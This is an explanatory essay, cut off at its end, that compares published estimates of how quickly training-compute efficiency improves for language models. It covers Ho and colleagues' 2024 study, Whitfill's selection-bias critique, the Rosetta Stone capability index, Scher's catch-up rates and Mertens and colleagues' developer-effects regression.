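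Differences in training data and tests add noise to these estimates. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of better methods lowers perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by about 10%. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of one 1.3-billion-parameter model cut its perplexity on WikiText by 32%, as much as nearly four years of average progress. Such differences matter less if they are random over time, but they bias the trend if developers gradually adopted more favourable data or tests.

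### How much came from scale

Ho and colleagues used Shapley decomposition to divide up the improvement from one well-known model to another. The oldest model is a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads text one token at a time. The LSTM is an improved RNN. These figures are from the published paper and don't always add up to 100% because of rounding.

| From | To | Larger model | More data | Better methods |
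|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| RNN, 2012 | GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 83% | 0% | 18% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% |

Ho and colleagues conclude that scaling produced 60% to 95% of the gains and better methods produced 5% to 40%. Methods' share is smallest for the later pairs of models. GPT-2 came out about a year after the 2018 transformer, so methods had little time to improve, while OpenAI used a much larger model and dataset.

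These percentages reveal little about particular inventions. In the row from the LSTM to the transformer, better methods get only 18% of the credit, even though the transformer was probably the most important new architecture of the period. The formula has no term for architecture, so it gives a 2018 model two years of average progress over a 2016 model, whatever researchers invented in between. When Ho and colleagues added a term for the transformer, they estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 9.6× in the published version of their paper, worth about two years of average progress. They describe the decomposition as illustrative.

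### Compute and calendar time rose together

A more serious problem, which statisticians call collinearity, affects the rate itself. Developers used more compute and better methods almost every year, so it is hard to tell which one lowered a newer model's error.

Suppose the natural logarithm of the best models' error falls by 0.12 a year while their training compute grows 4× a year. The share of that fall due to compute depends on the compute exponent, which is how much the logarithm of the error falls when the logarithm of compute rises by one. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply an exponent of about 0.05. The table shows how compute's share changes if the true exponent is slightly different.

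| Compute exponent | Yearly fall due to compute | Yearly fall due to methods | Implied efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.055 | 0.065 | 5.0× a year |
| 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.051 | 2.8× a year |
| 0.06 | 0.083 | 0.037 | 1.8× a year |

All three rows fit the same history of the best models equally well. The exponent has such a large effect because it enters the calculation twice. With a lower exponent, more of the improvement is attributed to methods, and matching each bit of improvement would take more compute.

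To estimate the exponent, researchers need models of different sizes from the same year. Ho and colleagues have some, since their data cover eight orders of magnitude in compute, but they have few models from before 2017. They acknowledge that the correlation makes it hard to separate the two causes. They also tested whether progress sped up or slowed at various dates and found no strong evidence either way, though they could have missed a modest change with the data they had.

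Even a perfect separation would not establish what the time trend means. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the trend may reflect growing compute, because some methods save more compute at larger scale.

### When some labs have better methods than others

Comparing models of different sizes from the same year is also a problem because they usually come from different labs. Ho and colleagues' formula treats efficiency as depending only on the date, which implies that every lab had equally good methods and data at any given time. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption can bias the estimated rate in either direction.

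If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, their models do better for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole advantage to data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of efficiency gain, h/β, is too low. The opposite happens if labs with better methods use less data because they need less. In Whitfill's example, Anthropic has much better methods than xAI and can release the leading model with a modest dataset, so it has no reason to collect more. Because a good model is then paired with a small dataset, the regression underestimates β and overestimates the rate of efficiency gain.

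Whitfill tested the size of the effect with simulated data. He kept the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, assigned each model's methods a random quality, and generated errors assuming that efficiency truly grew 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns that the exact numbers depend on how much quality varies between labs, which he had to assume.

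There is some evidence that the bias is upward. In controlled experiments, researchers train models with the same methods on different amounts of data, which removes differences between labs. These experiments put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. Dividing by a β nine times too small would make the estimated growth rate nine times too high. Correcting this would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years and reduce growth from 2.8× a year to about 1.12×.

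Whitfill calls this a first-pass calculation, and the exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues point to the range of their data, in which about 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Scaling laws with very different exponents have similar slopes over much of that range.

Another possible reason is that their preferred formula omits L₀. The experimental exponent describes only the avoidable part of the error, which falls faster in percentage terms than the total error. Omitting L₀ would therefore lower β, but it would lower h in about the same proportion, so h/β would hardly change. If this is why the exponents differ, the factor of nine is mostly an artefact. Ho and colleagues doubt that L₀ explains the difference, because a version of the formula that included it gave similar exponents. But in that version the estimate of L₀ for WikiText-103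 was about zero, so the check was weak.

Ho replied in 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He agreed that the assumption of equal quality is "clearly false" and called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that efficiency grows severalfold each year, partly because different methods give similar rates. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores substantially higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates a gain of 2× to 5× a year from this comparison.

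The comparison is hard to reconcile with a gain of only 12% a year, so a full ninefold correction is probably too large. A smaller correction is still possible, and different methods can agree partly because they share weaknesses, such as uncertain compute data. Ho's best guess is now 10× a year, with an 80% credible interval of 2× to 50×. This includes post-training, which the 2024 study left out, so it does not directly replace the older figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses newer models, also gives higher rates.

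Whitfill recommends experiments that vary compute or methods independently, or historical cases in which something changed a lab's compute without affecting its methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses another partial remedy, estimating each developer's quality separately.

### Why the published intervals differ

People quote different intervals for the 2024 study, partly because the paper was revised and partly because they use different estimates from it.

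| Version and estimate | Halving time | Interval | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.4×) |
| March 2024, ten best candidates | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) | 2.9× (1.6× to 256×) |
| Published, preferred formula | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) | 3.9× (2.1× to 12×) |
| Published, all main structures | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 (90%) | 3.0× (1.4× to 133×) |

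The abstracts of both versions give a halving time of about eight months, or 2.83× a year, but the interval goes from 5 to 14 months in the first to 2 to 22 months in the published one. Much of this apparent widening arises because the first interval covers only the preferred formula, while the second also covers uncertainty about which formula is right. The first version already contained an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months for its ten best candidate formulas. For the published version, Ho and colleagues also corrected errors in the data and pooled a wider variety of formulas.

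Ho's 2026 essay gives a range of 1.5× to 64× a year, which is the published interval for the halving time, 22 months to 2 months, converted to yearly rates. The upper end is very sensitive to rounding, because a halving time of 1.7 months instead of 2 would make it 133×. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates. The essay calls the range a 95% interval, but the published abstract calls it a 90% interval. Whitfill found a bug in the study's code, but according to Ho it did not change the numbers much.

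The revision had a larger effect on the estimate for Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and training data that DeepMind researchers found in 2022. The first version of the paper put its compute-equivalent gain at 1.75× to 4×, which Epoch AI counted as 8 to 16 months of progress. The published version puts the gain at 1.25× to 1.6×, or about three to five months of progress at an eight-month halving time.

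### What the 22,000× covers

The study's best-known total is a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. The data begin in 2012, but the total starts in 2014 because that is the date of the earliest model whose training compute is known. Hernandez and Brown's 44× covers seven years of image classification, from 2012 to 2019. The two totals look far apart mainly because small differences in yearly rates compound. Hernandez and Brown's rate of about 1.7× a year would give about 120× over nine years.

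The 22,000× figure is extrapolated from the yearly rate and matches nine years at a halving time of 7.5 months. At the rounded halving time of eight months, or 2.83× a year, nine years would give only about 12,000×, and reaching 22,000× would take 9.6 years. The published interval for the halving time, 2 to 22 months, gives a nine-year total anywhere between 30× and more than 10¹⁶×.

Ho and colleagues observed no efficiency gain as large as 10,000× between any two models in their data. They caution that a method that helps a large model may do little for a small one, so modern methods might not let a tiny model match one trained with 22,000 times as much compute. Later experiments on small training runs, extrapolated to much larger ones, suggest that most of the efficiency gain depends on scale.

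## Estimating efficiency from combined benchmark scores

The 2024 estimate for language models covers models only up to 2023 and is based on prediction error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covers newer models and combines many benchmarks into one capability scale, because a single benchmark is useful only for a year or two. Its main estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The method became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, wrote the paper with Jean-Stanislas Denain and three other researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, with funding from Google DeepMind.

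### Putting many tests on one scale

Ho and Denain's team adapted a technique that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ, as in the formula for image classifiers, keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes the current version of the index, compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

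The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit allows comparisons between two models with no benchmark in common, as long as other models have scores on the benchmarks of both. To ensure enough overlap, the team dropped models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks.

The formula doesn't fix the units of capability, because doubling every C and D and halving every α would leave the predicted scores unchanged. The team therefore set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, which is too easy to show much difference between them. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65, it predicts 26% and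 50%.

The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It has a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The two models are 0.84 units apart in the original paper, so one unit in the paper equals roughly 24 ECI points.

A single number is a fairly good summary of what models can do. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between 15 benchmarks, so models mostly come in a similar order whichever test is used. Correlations between benchmarks of different kinds, such as maths and coding, were no weaker than those between benchmarks of the same kind. However, Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken, while Google's Gemini models do the opposite.

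### Separating compute from software

The team then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the capability gained each time the natural logarithm of compute rises by one, and b is the quality of the model's methods and data. Fitting one line to all the models would have the same collinearity problem as before, so the team estimated k within model families, which are groups of models that one developer trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. This also prevents the differences between labs that Whitfill warned about from affecting the estimate of k.

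Only three model families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. Their average k is 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

With k known, b can be calculated for any model whose compute is known, as C − k × ln(F). Among frontier models, excluding those that learned from the outputs of other models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To convert this into compute, take an old and a new model with equal capability:

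k × ln(F_old) + b_old = k × ln(F_new) + b_new

F_old / F_new = exp((b_new − b_old) / k)

For models one year apart, the ratio is exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9, or about 6×.

The result depends heavily on which family k comes from. The last column of the table shows the yearly rise in b divided by 0.55, the yearly rise in frontier capability on the same scale.

| Source of k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) | Software's share of the frontier gain |
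|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) | 47% |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) | 55% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) | 73% |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× | 54% |

Like the compute exponent in the 2024 study, k enters the calculation twice, so a low value sharply raises the efficiency gain. Software's share varies much less because k affects it only through the rise in b.

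Ho and Denain's team distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Newer scores from Epoch AI suggest that its k is low because the largest model gained less from additional compute. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scores 115.4 on the ECI, the 70-billion version 125.5 and the 405-billion version 129.0. Meta trained all three on the same text, so their compute is roughly proportional to their size. Each doubling of compute therefore added about 3.2 points between the first two models but only 1.4 between the last two.

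If compute brings smaller returns at the frontier, the true k for frontier models is below the average and efficiency is improving faster than 6× a year. But the scores are too uncertain to confirm this, with a 90% interval of 104 to 121 for the smallest model. The flattening may also come from how Meta balanced model size against data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* found a similar flattening when it measured capability by time horizon, and adjusting for this balance made the relationship straighter.

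### Software's share of frontier progress

Between 2023 and late 2025, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or roughly 13 ECI points. The rise in b accounts for 0.297 of this, or 54%. The remaining 0.253 should come from compute, which would require compute to grow by a factor of exp(0.253 / 0.168) ≈ 4.5 a year. This is close to the measured growth of frontier training compute, which Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts at 5× a year.

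However, the two figures come from different samples. The 0.55 covers every model that set a capability record, while the 0.297 covers only those with a compute estimate and without distillation. The interval for the frontier trend alone allows a software share of 44% to 66%, with compute growing between 9× and 2.5× a year.

The match with measured compute growth also doesn't confirm that k is right. If both figures came from the same models, the part left for compute would equal k times the growth in log compute for any k. The three values of k in the table imply compute growth of 3.5× to 4.3× a year, so they all match about equally well.

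Because capability in this model rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, a Shapley decomposition would also give 54%. The calculation assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale. The team could not test this assumption because they had too few frontier models with very different amounts of compute.

### Other estimates from the same scores

The paper's appendix shows how much the efficiency estimate changes with the statistical method. When the team estimated k, the effect of compute, from all models with known compute, they got 0.22 and an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year (95% interval 1.1× to 6.5×). They note that this k is probably too high because it includes some of the effect of better methods. When they added the release date to the regression, the gain rose to 20× a year (7× to 40×), which corresponds to a k of about 0.12, a little over half the first estimate.

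The estimate also depends on which models define the frontier. The 6× figure follows the most capable models. Following the models with the highest b, whatever their size, gives an estimate of 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×. The most capable model at any time may lead because of a very large training run rather than unusually good methods.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined benchmarks individually and found much less change on most of them. They collected about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 and estimated, for each of six benchmarks, the score that the best models reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted these boundaries to earlier generations of models and tested them on later ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models that stayed within the old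 boundary was within 2 percentage points of what they expected. The boundary advanced steadily only in mathematical reasoning.

This is hard to reconcile with a uniform sixfold gain every year. One possible explanation is that many developers were catching up with the best methods, which would raise the average model without moving the boundary. Another is that efficiency improved mainly on the kinds of task developers were working on, such as maths. An index that adds harder benchmarks as models improve will give more weight to such tasks than a fixed set of six benchmarks.

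### Following the least compute needed for a score

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates efficiency gains without estimating k. It uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of 5, Scher listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that had done so, then fitted a line to their compute over time. The slope of the line is the yearly efficiency gain for that score.

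The models came out between March 2023 and September 2025. The median slope was 16× a year. Scher also calculated an average using subjective weights and got 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×.

Much of the difference between Scher's weighted average and median comes from a single score. For models scoring at least 45, the fitted gain was about 30,000× a year. Excluding that estimate would lower the weighted average from 57× to about 25× but leave the median at about 16×, so the median is the better summary.

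Lines like these can become implausibly steep when two models come out close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. OpenAI probably already had more efficient methods than xAI, and did not invent a fivefold improvement in that month.

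One critic argued that Scher's results depended heavily on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people in the field think their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for less efficient methods. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a score, the next lab to reach it will seem to have made a large advance in efficiency. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the objection was wrong, but still considered the method unreliable because the slopes vary so widely.

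Scher's method always selects the model with the lowest compute estimate, so if Epoch underestimates a model's compute by a large factor, that model is likely to end up on the line. Overestimates mostly drop out, unless the model was the first to reach the score. The chance of a large underestimate grows as more models come out, and this makes the line too steep. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× a year because of a few wrong compute estimates, which Scher corrected.

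Another problem is that many closed models have no reliable compute estimate. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute. If the data had included o1, the line would have started lower and been less steep.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a similar analysis in its appendix, which finds a median of 10× a year and a range of 2× to 400× across capability levels. The paper gives this less weight than its main method because each line rests on so few models. Scher replies that the main method rests on even fewer, since k comes from only 12 models. Both points are right, because the main method uses many models to measure the trend in b but depends entirely on those 12 to convert it into compute.

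Individual comparisons show some gains well above 3× a year. Scher estimates that Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B with about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba released about seven and a half months later, outperformed it with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is an elevenfold reduction in training compute, equivalent to 47× a year. But Scher chose the pair partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time. The newer model also generates many more tokens before it answers, so part of the compute has moved from training to use.

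Scher and the critic disagreed about the method but forecast similar reductions in the training compute needed to reach a given score. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after training with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction.

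### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher measured catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model already reached. Forecasters of frontier AI usually want to know how much improved methods raise the capability of the best models for a given amount of compute. The two rates are the same if capability plotted against compute follows parallel lines for old and new methods. In practice, catch-up could be faster for several reasons.

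A lab that is catching up can train on the outputs of the model it is trying to match. It knows that the goal is achievable, and it may know roughly how the first lab did it. The first lab may also have used more compute than it needed, because being first was worth the extra spending. None of this necessarily helps anyone build a model better than the current best.

Frontier progress is harder to measure because it depends on how much compute the old methods would have needed to match today's best model. Ho and Denain's team estimates this by extending the line for each Llama family. Scher does not need to extrapolate, because both the earlier and the later model exist.

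Catch-up progress matters most for how quickly a capability spreads. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of 3× to 60× a year and warns that rules based on training compute would need ever lower thresholds. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough after a little over four years at 3× a year, 20 months at 16×, and about 13 months at 60×.

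Capabilities spread quickly. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones on the ECI, according to Epoch AI. But this lag isn't enough to calculate the rate of catch-up progress, because the open models' developers may also have increased their compute.

The rate matters just as much for forecasts of whether AI could speed up its own development. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated AI research with fixed amounts of compute and human labour. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli notes that published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. A forecast of this kind should not use a catch-up rate unless there is reason to think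 the same gains are available at the frontier.

### An estimate from time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker made a separate estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Their formula has the same structure as the one with k and b:

growth of efficiency = (growth of time horizon / γ) − growth of compute

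All three growth rates are yearly changes in the natural logarithm. The constant γ, which takes the place of k, is how much the logarithm of time horizon rises when the logarithm of compute rises by one. The estimate of γ, about 0.45, comes from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The result is an efficiency gain of 3.5× a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9× to 37×.

This supports a rate near 3× less than it appears to, because the gap between 3.5× and 6× understates the disagreement. The Rosetta Stone paper found that one unit of capability corresponds to a rise of 3.69 in the logarithm of time horizon. On the paper's scale, a γ of 0.45 therefore equals a k of 0.12, the same as for LLaMA 3.1 alone. With that k, the Rosetta Stone method gives 20× a year.

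Most of the difference comes from how fast capability grew in each dataset. METR found that time horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew about 3.3× a year. The frontier trend of 0.55 units a year, which starts in 2023, converts to time horizon growth of about 7.6× a year. If compute grew 4.5× a year in both cases, the formula gives an efficiency gain of about 3× with the slower trend and 19× with the faster one. Efficiency may have improved faster in recent years, or recent models may have improved more on benchmarks than on METR's longer tasks. Converting between the two scales is also approximate.

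### Models tuned to benchmarks

All these estimates would be too high if developers had increasingly trained their models to do well on benchmarks without making them better at anything else.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for this by dividing recent benchmarks into those for which at least one of eight leading developers had published its own model's score, and the rest. If developers tuned their models to the tests they advertise, the models should seem more capable on the first group. They did seem more capable, but only by 0.12 units, or about two to three months of frontier progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large (average p-value 0.22).

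Even a real difference of 0.12 would have only a moderate effect. If it had all built up over two years, it would account for 0.06 of the yearly rise in b, and correcting for it would lower the efficiency gain from 6× to about 4× a year. But the test can't detect tuning that raises scores on both groups. A model trained heavily on short maths problems with definite answers will probably also do better on unadvertised maths tests, without necessarily becoming more useful for other work.

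The problem is probably worse for Scher's estimate. The Artificial Analysis index gives a lot of weight to recent benchmarks, including tests that require models to use software tools over many steps. Hardly anyone trained models for such tasks in 2023, so older models score poorly on them relative to their compute. Some of the measured gain therefore reflects a change in developers' goals. Scher considers this acceptable because people now want models to do these tasks. That is reasonable for predicting how cheaply someone could soon build a model as useful as today's, but the estimate is a poor measure of general improvement in training methods.

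In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho suggests that tuning is a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates, because models apply much of what they learn to new tasks.

### The published rates compared

The table lists the main published estimates for language models. It includes a 2025 guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The ranges are not directly comparable because some are statistical intervals, some show how much the result varies between model families or scores, and some are personal judgements.

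| Source | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with a time trend, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Time horizon and compute | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× (95%) |
| Amodei, 2025 | Informal guess | 4× | none given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | k from Llama families, trend in b | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
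| The same paper | Least compute for a given capability | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× across levels |
| The same paper | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| MIRI (Scher), 2025 | Least compute for a given score | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted) | 2× to 30,000× across scores |
| Scher's overall judgement | All evidence, catch-up only | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Ho's overall judgement, 2026 | All evidence, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

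The estimates share much of their evidence. Most of them rely on Epoch AI's compute figures, and two take the effect of compute partly or wholly from Llama models. Their agreement that efficiency improves several-fold a year is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent estimates would be. The higher figures mostly come from newer models, from methods that measure catching up, or from both. A rate of 3× a year is probably too low for recent models once post-training is included, but the data don't show whether the rate at the frontier is closer to 5× or 15×.

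Ho finds even his own best guess hard to explain. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. At 10× a year, efficiency would have risen about a million-fold in that time, yet the two models' architectures are not very different. He suspects much of the gain came from better data and from a few innovations that save more compute as training runs get larger.

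## Differences between developers, and evidence from prices

The 2024 estimate for language models assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date, which Whitfill argues could bias it in either direction. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Matthias Mertens and two colleagues at MIT partly address this problem by estimating each major developer's efficiency separately. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, whereas *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* attributes about half of frontier progress to software. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in which models the studies compare and in the estimates of how much compute those models used.

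### A regression with developer effects

Mertens and colleagues collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They adjusted the scores for random guessing and fitted this formula:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which can rise linearly even though the score cannot pass 100%. The period term measures progress that all developers share, using three periods of nine to twelve months. The developer term gives each of ten major developers a constant advantage over small ones. The residual is whatever is specific to one model.

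They estimate β at 0.789, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 30% to about 49%. Dividing any other effect by β converts it into compute. With compute and developer held constant, models from the last period score 0.692 higher in log-odds than models from the first:

10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

Shared progress therefore made compute 7.5 times as effective. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain was roughly 3.5× a year.

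That rate is sensitive to the choice of period and sample. The effect for the middle period is 0.702, so the regression shows no shared progress between the middle period and the last. For the 122 models from major developers, the published coefficients imply a gain of only 2.2×. When Mertens and colleagues split those models by training compute, the coefficients imply 1.7× for the half with less compute and 51× for the half with more, where extra compute raises scores much less.

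Compute efficiency varies more between developers than between periods. DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, Microsoft about 60 times and Nvidia about 61 times. The estimate for OpenAI is about 10 times, but its standard error is nearly as large as the effect, so OpenAI is not statistically distinguishable from a small developer. Neither are Anthropic and xAI. Most of the large, well-measured advantages are for companies that released small models.

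Models from the same developer also differ widely. After adjusting for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times less compute than one at the 10th. Some of this spread may reflect changes over time, because the regression gives each developer a single fixed advantage. If a lab's methods improved faster than its rivals' during these years, the difference would end up in the residual, so developer effects only partly answer Whitfill's criticism. The sample of 809 models is also less varied than its size suggests, since 770 of them derive from 211 base models.

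### Why compute gets most of the credit at the frontier

To explain progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compare the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7 and the difference between OpenAI and Meta +0.3. The residual contributed −1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute predicted. The 80% to 90% figure instead refers to the share of each model's score that compute explains, which rises from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5.

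By their figures, training compute grew from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, or 5,000-fold, in the 19 months between the two releases. At the usual frontier rate of 4× to 5× a year, it would have grown about tenfold.

One reason for the difference is the starting point. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 came out four months before Llama 2 70B and led the ECI for about a year. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 26 times the compute of Llama 2 70B.

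The other reason is the figure for GPT-4.5, which is about ten times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was only 6.4 × 10²⁵. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter article, estimates ten times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10²⁶. It guesses that GPT-4.5 has 5 to 7 trillion parameters but uses only about 600 billion on each token. Using all the parameters in the 6 × N × D formula, instead of just the active ones, would make the result about ten times too high.

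Figures for DeepSeek-V3, whose design is public, suggest that this is what happened. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them on each token, a ratio of 18. Mertens and colleagues estimate its training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, 19 times Epoch AI's figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴.

DeepSeek-V3 became the top model when Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the closed models whose sizes are only outsiders' guesses, and they concluded that compute still dominated. The table keeps their β of 0.789 and replaces only their compute figure for the newer model with Epoch's.

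| Comparison | Growth in compute | Share of the gain due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, original figure | 5,000× | 115% |
| Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, Epoch's figure | 480× | 83% |
| Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, original figure | 80× | 81% |
| Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, Epoch's figure | 4× | 27% |

These shares are rough, because refitting the formula to corrected data would change β somewhat. But when the parameters are counted properly, the check that seemed to confirm the dominance of compute is evidence against it.

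Starting the comparison from GPT-4 brings the result close to that of the other studies. GPT-4.5 used about 18 times as much compute as GPT-4, which adds 1.0 in log-odds, while shared progress adds 0.7. Compute therefore accounts for 59% of their sum, or 42% with the coefficients for the larger half of major developers' models.

Compute's estimated share depends just as much on which model is chosen as the end point. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, three days before GPT-4.5. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4.5 scores 12 ECI points above GPT-4, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 16 points above it with only 1.6 times GPT-4's compute. The average k in the Rosetta Stone paper implies a gain of about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, compute accounts for nearly all of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, but only about a tenth of the gain from GPT-4 to Claude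 3.7 Sonnet.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 5× a year over the same period, but those runs didn't always produce the best models.

Many of the best models of that time reasoned before answering, and Mertens and colleagues excluded ten such models because they had no data on the compute used while answering. With these models included, frontier progress appeared to depend less on scale, although compute remained the largest driver.

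The benchmark seems to matter much less. When Mertens and colleagues used MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gain from shared progress rose from 7.5× to 11×, but compute still explained about three quarters of frontier performance. Compute also gets nearly all the credit for GPT-4.5 on the ECI, a very different measure.

### Smaller models at the same level

Mertens and colleagues find that efficiency matters far more below the frontier. They tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro. Its training compute fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to this reduction. Including small developers raises the reduction to 8,000-fold.

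Part of that saving appears only because Minitron's recorded compute leaves out the training of the larger model it was made from. Nvidia cut down that model and trained the result to imitate the original. The recorded compute corresponds to only about 100 billion training tokens, very few for a modern model. Users still benefit, because a small model is cheap to run however its developer made it.

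### The falling price of a fixed score

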